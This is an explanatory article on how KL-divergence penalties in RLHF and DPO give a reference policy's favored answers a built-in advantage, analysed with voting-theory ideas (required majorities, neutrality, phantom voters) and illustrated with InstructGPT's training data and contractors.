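# Status-quo bias in AI fine-tuning: how KL penalties favor the outputs of a reference policy

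## What a reference policy is and why fine-tuning is held close to it

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the user sees one answer drawn from that distribution. Researchers call this mapping from prompts to probabilities a *policy*. Companies rarely release a policy straight from its first round of training. They adjust it, or fine-tune it, on human judgments about which answers are better, and they usually penalize it for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the *reference policy* and written π_ref.

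Engineers introduced the penalty as a technical safeguard, but it also gives an advantage to answers that the earlier model already favored. This matters to anyone who thinks of the human judgments as votes. Suppose a user asks how to open a letter to a company without knowing who will read it. The established answer is "Dear Sir or Madam", and a newer rival is "Dear hiring team".

### From text to a reward

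Training starts with *pretraining*, in which developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. If four in five formal letters in the text open with "Dear Sir or Madam", the network learns to give that opening a probability of about 80% in such letters. It learns the frequencies of undesirable patterns as well as desirable ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to have information about the misconception, but not to assert it half the time.

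The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training on example answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its own writer. In the letter case, a company might hire writers who use the two openings equally often, and SFT on their letters would move the model from 80–20 toward an even split. This is still imitation, and the model learns to copy a poor example much as it does a good one.

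*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) adds a step in which labelers see a prompt with two or more answers and pick the best. For a post by a nervous twenty-year-old with a first date at the beach, one of Stiennon's models produced a summary asking what to bring and what to do, while another's mentioned that this was his first date ever and that he would be cycling there. The researchers agreed with one another about which summary was better only about 73% of the time, so disagreement is normal even on an uncontroversial task like this. An earlier OpenAI project, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 but switched to comparisons because two good labelers would often use the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed.

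Developers then turn the comparisons into a *reward*, a single number r(y) for each answer y. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. If 75% of labelers prefer "Dear hiring team" to "Dear Sir or Madam", its reward must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. These percentages depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them. In the second half of RLHF, the policy generates answers, a reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well.

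The Bradley–Terry model suits labelers who all judge the same quality, with some noise. When labelers want different things, fitting the model becomes a way of adding up their votes, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The result for each answer is what election theory calls its *Borda score*, the average share of voters who prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. Suppose a prompt asks what to cook for guests, and the candidates are risotto, chili and liver. Chili beats risotto with 55% of voters and beats liver with 60%, while risotto beats liver with 90%. If each rival is equally likely to be drawn, risotto scores (45 + 90)/2 = 67.5%, chili (55 + 60)/2 = 57.5%, and liver 25%. Risotto wins, although a majority of voters prefer chili to risotto.

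Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers in exactly this order. When the rewards best fit the votes, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score, and answers with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates. The proof assumes that developers know the vote on every pair and can give each answer any reward. Real reward models are trained on only a few of the pairs and have to generalize from them. Developers also usually draw the random competing answers from the SFT model, so an answer's score depends partly on which answers that model tends to produce.

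### The penalty

Left alone with the reward, a perfect optimizer would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

(expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are equal. The *penalty coefficient* β sets how much each unit of divergence costs, so a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. The definition is

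KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all answers y.

Suppose a reference policy gives "Dear Sir or Madam" 80% of the probability and "Dear hiring team" 20%. A new policy that splits evenly between them has a divergence of 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.223. A policy that always gives the old opening has the same divergence, ln(1/0.8), or 0.223. One that always gives the new opening has a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.609, which is about seven times as large. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the divergence is large when the new model puts substantial probability on something the reference rarely produces. It would be infinite if the new model gave any probability to an answer to which the reference gave none. Language models seldom assign a token a probability of exactly zero, but, as *From Approximation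 to Emergence* (2026) notes, the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

### Deriving the optimum

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and whether the reference policy's outputs have a built-in advantage depends on the form of that solution. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation, which takes five steps for a single prompt.

1. Write the reward and the penalty as one sum: maximize Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].
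2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum: minimize Σ π(y) · [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].
3. Since r(y)/β equals ln exp(r(y)/β), move it inside the logarithm: minimize Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))).
4. The denominator looks like a distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Call its sum Z, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z.
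5. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore at π = π*.

The best policy under the penalty is thus

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The reference probability comes in as a multiplier, and the votes come in as another.

In the letter case, suppose 75% of labelers prefer "Dear hiring team" and β is 1. The new opening's weight is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the old one's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Dividing each by their sum gives the new opening 43% and the old one 57%, so the optimal policy still uses the old opening more often, even though most labelers prefer the new one. If β is 0.1, the new opening's multiplier rises from 3 to 3¹⁰, about 59,000, and the optimal policy almost never uses the old one.

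Published values of β are often closer to the second case. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards and the reference probabilities of complete answers, which can differ by far more than four to one.

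Halpern and colleagues point out that the answer with the higher Borda score always gains more *relative to the reference*, but does not necessarily end up more probable. The votes determine how much each answer's probability is multiplied, so the final ranking also depends on the probabilities under the reference policy.

The formula describes a target that training may fail to reach. Ziegler and colleagues stated it in 2019 and used it to check a small model whose true reward they knew. After two million training episodes, the model's reward was still well below the highest possible at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Longer training closed most of the gap.

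### DPO: the reference inside the loss

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Their idea was to read the formula backwards. If π* is the reference tilted by the reward, then the tilt reveals the reward:

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Z is hard to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same β · ln Z, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of each human choice in terms of the policy and the reference alone. Writing y_w for the answer a labeler chose and y_l for the one the labeler rejected, the predicted chance of that choice is

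σ( β · ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β · ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this chance, averaged over the comparisons, and training adjusts π to make it small.

Training begins with π equal to π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the prediction is 50%, whatever the reference favors. To match a 75% vote for the new openings at β = 1, the ratio of new openings to old ones has to triple, from 1:4 to 3:4. The new openings then make up 43% and the old ones 57%, the same split as before. This procedure subtracts no penalty, but the reference has exactly the same influence as in RLHF because the loss measures every preference as a change from the reference.

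The two methods can still differ in practice. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training, point out that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimum. Before training reaches that point, nothing actively keeps the model close to the reference, which makes overfitting easier. They add that the implied reward is poorly calibrated for answers that are very unlikely under the reference.

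### Where the penalty came from, and what can serve as reference

Researchers first used penalties of this kind on dialogue agents, and in 2019 Ziegler's group at OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters. They wanted to keep the model's answers varied and within the kinds of text for which the learned reward was valid. In tasks where labelers judged only style, they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed it, a model training against an automatic sentiment score produced gibberish that scored 99.97% positive, an extreme case of reward over-optimization. A year later Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty for larger models, with the SFT model as the reference, and also cited variety and the limits of the learned reward as reasons. Preventing over-optimization is still the main argument for the penalty.

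A bug in the 2019 project suggests that the penalty can preserve fluent language without keeping the content acceptable. A code change reversed the sign of the reward and, by luck, the sign of the penalty too, so training favored text that humans would rate lowest while still keeping the model close to natural language. The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low. The researchers slept through the training run, and by its end the model produced only explicit text, which was still coherent because the model had stayed near the reference.

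Lambert reports that a KL penalty toward a reference is still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes the reference in a standard pipeline as a frozen checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that no longer changes. There are three main candidates for this model, each with a different training history that affects the penalty.

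The reference can be a *pretrained model*, whose probabilities reflect the frequencies of its training text. Ziegler's group used one for summarization, but for the style tasks they first tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books, so even this early reference depended partly on which text they chose. The usual choice is an *SFT model*, which reflects both its pretraining and the habits of the people who wrote the example answers. When a public set of comparisons doesn't include the SFT model, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute by training a model on the preferred answers. Developers can also use a model that has already been through preference training. Lambert mentions earlier reinforcement learning checkpoints, and a *previously deployed model* would be a natural example. Its probabilities already combine an earlier round of human preferences with the probabilities of an earlier reference.

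The choice of reference policy can decide which greeting the model uses most. With the pretrained 80–20 reference and β = 1, a 75% vote for "Dear hiring team" gave it 43% of the answers. With the hired writers' SFT model as the reference, which is split evenly, the same vote gives it 75%.

*Status-quo bias* is extra weight given to an option because it is the existing one, beyond what its merits or its supporters justify. The weight a reference carries may be justified, so the difference may not be a bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reference as encoding fluency and a prior over reasonable responses, which a few thousand comparisons could hardly supply. For the opening of a letter, though, the 80% reflects little more than how people used to write. Whether the penalty favors the status quo depends on the required majority, meaning the share of voters the newer answer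 needs before the model gives it at least half the time, and on whether the old frequencies contain anything the voters failed to take into account.

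## How the penalty works as a default option in a vote

When an assembly votes on a proposal, the existing rule is usually the *default option*, which stands unless enough members vote to replace it. A KL penalty puts the reference policy's favored answer in a similar position. If there are only two possible answers, a short formula gives the share of voters needed to displace the favored one.

### A vote between two answers

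Suppose users ask whether schools should still teach cursive handwriting. The reference policy gives the established answer, yes, 90% of the time and the rival answer, no, 10%, because most of its training text dates from years when few people questioned cursive lessons. The developers then ask a group of voters which answer is better, and 70% prefer no.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β). Dividing one answer's probability by the other's removes the normalizing sum Z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the difference in reward equals the odds of the vote, 70 to 30. If p is the share of voters who prefer the rival, then

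π*(rival)/π*(established) = [π_ref(rival)/π_ref(established)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this for both RLHF and DPO in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. In the cursive case, the first factor is 1/9. At β = 1 the second factor is 7/3, so the model answers no 0.259 times for every yes, and the rival's share is 0.259/1.259, or 20.6%. At β = 0.5 the second factor becomes (7/3)², and the rival's share is 37.7%. At β = 0.1 it becomes (7/3)¹⁰, about 4,784, and the share is 99.8%.

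The same calculation gives the rival's share of the model's answers for other results of the vote:

| Voters who prefer the rival | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 86.5% |
| 70% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 30.8% | 64.0% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |

If the reference were evenly split, a rival with 70% of the vote would get 70% of the answers at β = 1, 84.5% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. The 90–10 reference therefore lowers the rival's share by 49 percentage points at β = 1 and 47 at β = 0.5, but only about 0.2 at β = 0.1.

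### The required majority

The *reference odds*, R, are the reference policy's probability of the established answer divided by its probability of the rival, which is 9 in this example. The rival gets at least half of the answers when the right-hand side of the formula is at least 1:

1. [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β) ≥ R.
2. Raise both sides to the power β: p/(1 − p) ≥ R^β.
3. Solve for p: p ≥ R^β/(1 + R^β).

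The last expression is the *required majority*. For R = 9, it is 90% at β = 1, 75% at β = 0.5 and 55.5% at β = 0.1. A 70% vote meets only the last of these requirements.

At β = 1, the required majority equals the established answer's share under the reference. If the reference gives an answer nine times in ten, overturning it takes nine voters in ten. The required majority falls toward one half as β falls toward zero. But even a small β leaves the established answer with an advantage if the reference favors it strongly enough. A rival that the reference gives once in a million times needs 80% of the vote at β = 0.1 and 99.9% at β = 0.5.

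Logarithms turn the advantage into a head start. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in the form

ln π*(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant,

in which the reference and the reward simply add. The established answer starts ahead by ln 9, or 2.20. To draw level, the rival needs a reward that is higher by β · ln 9, which is 2.20 at β = 1, 1.10 at β = 0.5 and 0.22 at β = 0.1.

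### What the arithmetic assumes

These percentages come from the formula, not from measurements of a trained model. They assume that the model chooses between only two answers, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the reward is the Bradley–Terry reward for the recorded votes. The scale of the reward matters as much as β does. Doubling every reward has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.5.

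With more than two answers, the ratio between any two answers' probabilities still depends on their reference odds and their difference in reward. But that difference may no longer match the vote between the two, since it also reflects how each did against other answers. The rival can also overtake the established answer with less than half of the total probability.

The recorded votes may exaggerate the majority. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use a single rater for each comparison or publish only the majority's choice. In principle, a reward model can still learn a 70–30 split from single raters if it sees many similar prompts with one vote each. Majority labels, however, distort the split. Suppose that five voters judge each prompt and the developers keep only the winner. If 70% of the population prefers no, about 84% of the panels will choose it. The model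 then answers no 36% of the time at β = 1 instead of 21%, and 75% of the time at β = 0.5 instead of 38%. If the whole electorate judged each prompt and the developers kept only the winner, the 70% would become 100%, the ideal difference in reward would be infinite, and the default would have no effect. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems deliberately keep only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise.

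Recorded votes may also understate a majority's support. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. People choose with some randomness, so those with a mild preference pick their favorite only 73% of the time, while those with a strong preference almost always pick theirs. The first option therefore gets about 51% of the recorded votes. If it were the rival in the cursive example, the model would give it only 15% of the time even at β = 0.1. The p in the formula is thus a share of recorded choices, which can be far from the share of people who hold a view. In this population the default helps, because the strong preferences of the 30% outweigh the mild ones of the 70%. It would do harm if the intense minority wanted the rival.

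The assumption of exact optimization holds least well in practice. Chen and colleagues tested it with *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which a model gives the preferred text a higher probability than the rejected one. For four openly available chat models, they computed the accuracy that perfect training would have produced from each model's reference, using a range of β values. The median was 93% for one model and 99% for the other three, so on this dataset the default should rarely have blocked a majority. The models' actual accuracies were between 40% and 42%.

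They also trained three smaller or older models with DPO on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In one run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference ranked wrongly when the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, which is where developers would normally stop.

DPO's loss on a comparison starts at ln 2, or 0.693, and falls as the model's predicted chance of the voter's choice rises. Chen and colleagues prove that the model ranks that choice first only once the loss has fallen below a threshold that depends on β and the reference odds, so training can reduce the loss without changing which answer comes first. Their threshold can be rearranged as minus the natural logarithm of the required majority. For R = 9 and β = 1, the loss on a vote for the rival has to fall from 0.693 to below 0.105.

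These experiments used one training dataset and models of at most seven billion parameters, and they compared the probabilities of exact texts, which is a strict test. Still, they suggest that training often stops well short of the optimum, leaving the model closer to the reference than the formula predicts.

### Ties, missing answers and relative gains

A tied motion usually fails, and a tied vote has a similar effect here. If two answers earn equal rewards, their multipliers are equal and the ratio between them stays at 9 to 1. Such ties are common when a program checks answers and gives every correct one the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and point out that a weaker penalty does not help the rarer of two correct answers, because β only scales the effect of a difference in reward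 and here there is none. The model also keeps the reference's habits, at every value of β, on any matter where voters are evenly split or have no opinion.

An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever the multiplier, just as members of an assembly can't vote for a motion that nobody has put forward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the optimal policy. The votes can therefore make an established answer extremely rare but can't remove it, as long as its reward is finite.

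The votes determine only how much the rival gains on the established answer, relative to their starting probabilities. At β = 1, the rival's probability rises from 10% to 20.6%, a factor of 2.06, and the established answer's falls from 90% to 79.4%, a factor of 0.88. The first factor is 7/3 times the second, which matches the odds of the vote. A different reference would change both factors but not their ratio. This is the two-answer case of Halpern and colleagues' result about Borda scores and gains relative to the reference. The rival wins easily by this measure, but about four in five users still see the established answer.

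*BA-DPO* (2026) estimates how far each labeler leans toward some attribute of an answer, such as its length, while it trains the policy. Each comparison reveals only the sum of the policy's change relative to the reference and the labeler's leaning. The data can therefore show that one labeler leans further than another, but they can't separate a leaning common to all labelers from a change in the policy. In the paper's experiments, the reference policy is both the starting point for training and the standard for what counts as unbiased, although a requirement on the model's outputs could set that standard instead.

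### Opinions and wordings

The example so far treats "no" as one answer, but a language model produces strings of text, and thousands of different strings amount to a no. If the reward depends only on the opinion a string expresses, every wording of "no" has the same multiplier, exp(r(no)/β). The total probability of the opinion is then

π*(no) = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(no)/β)/Z, summed over all wordings y of "no",

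and the multiplier comes outside the sum. What remains inside is the reference's total probability of saying no in any wording, which is 10%. The odds that count are therefore 90 to 10, however many wordings each opinion has.

Using the odds of single strings instead can give absurd results. If the reference gives each token a probability of one half, a particular yes of 50 tokens is 2⁵⁰ times, or about a quadrillion times, as probable as a particular no of 100 tokens. With that number as R, the required majority would be 97% even at β = 0.1. The correct figure is still 55.5%, because that no is only one of a vast number of wordings that together make up the 10%. Chen and colleagues compare single strings in their rankings, and they found that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones. When they adjusted for length, the four chat models' accuracy rose to 53% or 54%, little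 better than chance. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that training preserves the relative probabilities of particular texts than that it preserves opinions.

Different wordings of the same opinion tie in the vote, so they keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the reference policy. A vote can change a model's answer about cursive from yes to no, but the model will still say no in the tone and favorite phrases that the reference policy would have used.

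Real rewards depend on style as well as opinion, so an opinion's multiplier is the average of its wordings' multipliers, weighted by their reference probabilities. When β is small, the highest-reward wordings dominate that average because the exponential magnifies differences in reward. An opinion can therefore become more common because the reference policy happens to include one high-reward way of expressing it.

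The number of wordings can also affect the reward itself. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates, so adding a paraphrase of one answer can change the learned rewards of others. In the earlier vote on what to cook, risotto had the highest Borda score when each rival was equally likely to be drawn, largely because it beat liver heavily. Suppose instead that the model mostly suggests variations on risotto and chili, so that liver is the rival in only one comparison in ten. Risotto's score is then 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 90, or 49.5%, and chili's is 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 60, or 55.5%. Chili now has the higher reward, although no voter has changed their mind. When the SFT model supplies both the sampled answers and the reference, how often it produces each answer affects the rewards as well as the starting probabilities. This problem doesn't arise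 with only two opinions, because a well-fitted difference in reward then depends on a single vote share.

### Neutrality and supermajorities

A default option violates the property that voting theory calls neutrality. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, showed that neutrality and three other conditions together single out simple majority rule when a group chooses between two alternatives. Hansen (2009), in lecture slides of the same title, gives the formal version. Each ballot is 1 for the first alternative, −1 for the second or 0 for indifference, and a rule turns any set of ballots into a group decision with one of the same three values.

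May's first condition is that the rule always gives a result. *Anonymity* means that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. *Neutrality* means that the rule favors neither alternative, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. *Positive responsiveness* means that if the group is tied or already leans toward an alternative, one more vote for that alternative makes it the winner. Any rule other than simple majority breaks at least one of these conditions.

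KL-penalized training always produces a policy. It treats voters alike if each contributes the same number of comparisons, and every extra vote for the rival raises the rival's share. But it isn't neutral between the two answers. If all the voters in the cursive example switched sides, 70% would prefer yes. At β = 1 the model would then answer yes 95.5% of the time, whereas it answered no only 20.6% of the time when 70% preferred no. At β = 0.1 training still isn't neutral, but the two figures are 99.998% and 99.8%, a difference few users would ever notice.

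Supermajority rules are designed to violate neutrality. Fishburn (1973) covers them in a chapter on special majorities, part of his treatment of choices between two alternatives. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, and a constitutional amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the states. When the reference odds are 9, the KL penalty sets a two-thirds requirement at a β of 0.32 and a three-quarters requirement at a β of 0.5.

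An old complaint about supermajority rules is that the status quo often couldn't win the required majority either. In the cursive vote at β = 0.5, for example, the rival needs 75% of the voters and has 70%, so the established answer keeps 62% of the model's output even though only 30% of the voters support it.

### Phantom voters

A default can also be described by the number of imaginary ballots it is worth. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced this idea in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). He considered options that lie along a line, such as temperatures for a shared room, where each voter has a favorite and likes other options less the further they are from it. He proved that if a rule uses only the voters' favorites, treats all voters alike and never rewards a voter for lying, it takes the median of the real ballots and a set of fixed extra ones, known as *phantom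 voters*. If three people want 18, 20 and 24 degrees, the median is 20. Adding two phantoms at 18 lowers the median to 18.

With only two options, the phantoms amount to a block of votes for one side. In the cursive example at β = 1, the rival needs the same majority as if 80 phantoms joined every 100 real voters and all voted yes. It would then need 90 of the 180 votes to tie, just as it needs 90% of the real voters to get half of the model's answers. For every 100 real voters, there are 50 phantoms at β = 0.5 and about 11 at β = 0.1. In general, there are (R^β − 1)/(R^β + 1) phantoms for each real voter.

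The number of phantom voters is set per real voter, so it grows with the electorate. Unlike an ordinary statistical prior, the reference doesn't count for less as evidence accumulates, because the formula uses the share of voters who prefer the rival, not the number of voters. At β = 1, ten thousand voters who split 70–30 lead to the same 20.6% as ten voters do. More comparisons only make the estimate of that share more precise.

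### Where the analogy fails

If an assembly requires a 90% supermajority, a proposal with 89% fails completely and one with 91% replaces the old rule for everyone. The penalty shifts answers more gradually. At β = 1 in the cursive example, an 89% vote gives the rival 47% of the answers and a 91% vote gives it 53%. The required majority is the vote at which the rival gets half the answers, so a rival that falls short still reaches some users. At β = 0.1, the rival's share rises much more steeply, and the result is closer to an ordinary vote. The rival gets 10% of the answers with half the voters behind it and 86.5% with three fifths.

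The default also varies from prompt to prompt. If a parent writes that her son hates cursive and asks whether he really needs it, the same reference policy might answer "no" 60% of the time. At β = 1, "no" then needs only 40% of the vote, and a 70% vote gives it 78% of the answers. Legislatures set different thresholds for different kinds of decision, but they fix them in advance, regardless of how a question is phrased. Choosing β = 0.5 doesn't by itself set a three-quarters rule, because the threshold also depends on the reference odds, which differ across millions of prompts, most of which the developer has never seen.

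No one votes on most of those prompts. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts an election, which has a fixed list of candidates and often assumes a full ballot from every voter, with preference training, in which each evaluator compares a few samples from an unlimited set. Preference training uses these votes to fit a reward model that can score answers nobody has judged. On a new prompt, p is therefore the reward model's prediction of how people would vote. If the reward model has learned nothing that distinguishes two answers, it predicts 50%, and the reference policy alone determines which one is favored.

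The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser established the term *status-quo bias* for a habit in human decisions in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one of their experiments, people had to decide how to invest an inheritance. Some read that the money came as cash, and others that most of it was already in one of the investments on offer. An investment was more popular when it was the existing one. The explanations they considered included the cost of switching, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and people's wish to stand by earlier choices. None of these applies to the penalty, which multiplies probabilities and would give the same advantage to any reference, even a new one written at random.

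Psychological status-quo bias can still enter through the votes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) argues that annotators systematically favor familiar text, and that this contributes to models losing variety after preference training. The reference is likely to find familiar text probable too, so the established answer can benefit from both the votes and the penalty. Suppose 75% of voters would prefer no if both answers felt equally familiar, but familiarity lowers this to 70%. At β = 0.5, the model then answers no 37.7% of the time instead of 50%. The penalty itself has a larger effect here, since the same 70% vote would give 84.5% with an evenly split reference.

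## Whose writing and choices the reference encodes: InstructGPT and an open model

The reference policy in the cursive example favored yes because most of its text was old. A real reference policy reflects many choices by its developers, who decide which text to collect and how often to repeat it, and then choose the people or models that write the example answers. Public documentation is detailed enough to trace many of these decisions for the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 in 2022, and the Olmo 3 models, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025.

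### GPT-3's text and OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Sixty percent of the training examples came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from WebText2, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. The developers considered lightly filtered web pages lower in quality than curated text, so they deliberately didn't weight the sources by size, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains. The filtered web pages came to 410 billion tokens, and training used the equivalent of only 44% of them.

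WebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes this threshold as a rough test of whether people found a link interesting or useful. Reddit users' votes thus helped select part of GPT-3's training text years before OpenAI paid anyone to compare answers.

For the next stage, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers. Applicants took a screening test, and the researchers favored those who agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Only 19 contractors answered an anonymous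 survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a university degree.

The contractors also followed instructions from the researchers, who answered their questions in a shared chat room. The customers had mostly joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that all these groups shaped the model and don't claim that any of them is the right source of preferences.

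OpenAI's researchers trained the reference policy separately from the SFT model they used as their main baseline. They made only two passes through the contractors' answers, compared with 16 for the baseline, and mixed in 10% pretraining text, so the reference probably stayed closer to GPT-3.

The penalty coefficient β was 0.02. OpenAI trained its reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and then only shifted all the rewards by a constant, so they are on the scale that the formula for the required majority assumes. With reference odds of 9 to 1, the required majority is 51.1%. Even with odds of a million to one, it is 56.9%. At the exact optimum, the reference could decide only questions on which the contractors were nearly tied. Training may have stopped well before that point. OpenAI ran it for 256,000 episodes, while Ziegler and colleagues' small test model was still short of its optimum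 after two million. The two projects differ too much for a direct comparison, however.

### A second anchor to old text

Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension, SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues addressed this with a variant called PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) and the pretraining text they added. It is the version they usually mean by "InstructGPT". Training maximizes

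(expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[ln π(x)],

where x is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, E is the average over such passages, and γ is 27.8. For every episode of reinforcement learning, the researchers used eight pretraining passages, or about two million in all.

The last term increases when the policy gives the old text a higher probability. It can also be written as a divergence:

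E[ln π(x)] = −KL(text ‖ π) − H(text).

H(text) is the entropy of the pretraining text, a measure of how varied the text is, and doesn't depend on the policy. Maximizing the new term therefore minimizes the policy's divergence from the text itself. This divergence reverses the usual order, so the new term penalizes the policy most when it gives very little probability to something the corpus contains.

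The ordinary penalty also applies only to answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining passages are drawn from all of GPT-3's corpus. The two interact because they affect the same set of weights. As a result, the formula for the optimal policy no longer exactly describes the target of training, and it omits some of the pretraining text's influence.

An experiment on the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, shows that a stronger KL penalty is no substitute for the new term. The researchers dropped that term, made the pretrained model the reference and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. At that β, overcoming reference odds of 9 would require a 98.8% majority. The model's reward fell sharply, yet its scores on the two reading tests never fully recovered. Setting γ to 20 or more restored the scores with little loss of reward.

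Two bias tests suggest how strongly the added text pulls a model back toward GPT-3. Winogender includes pairs of sentences that differ only in whether, say, a mechanic is "he" or "she". CrowS-Pairs has similar pairs that differ in other group markers, such as a first name. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly each model divided its probability within a pair, where 1 means an even split and 0 means that it always favors one sentence. For the largest models the averages were:

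| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO without pretraining text | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

Fine-tuning on the contractors' answers made the model much more one-sided, and adding the pretraining text brought its score back almost exactly to GPT-3's. The two smaller models show the same pattern. The scores measure only how evenly a model splits its probability, so two models with equal scores could still favor different sentences. The scores also no longer match when the prompt asks for a respectful answer. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 then scores 0.362 and PPO-ptx 0.243.

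### Who gets extra weight

OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for pages that resembled its own curated collections. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) applied a similar filter to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to count as high quality. The filter's scores didn't match other plausible standards, such as factual accuracy. A student at a small rural school would therefore tend to have less influence on a model like GPT-3 than an equally prolific student in a rich suburb.

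Human feedback can change whose opinions a model reflects. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) put questions from public opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It compared the distribution of each model's answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. The groups closest to the models trained with human feedback were noticeably more liberal, educated and wealthy than the groups closest to the base models.

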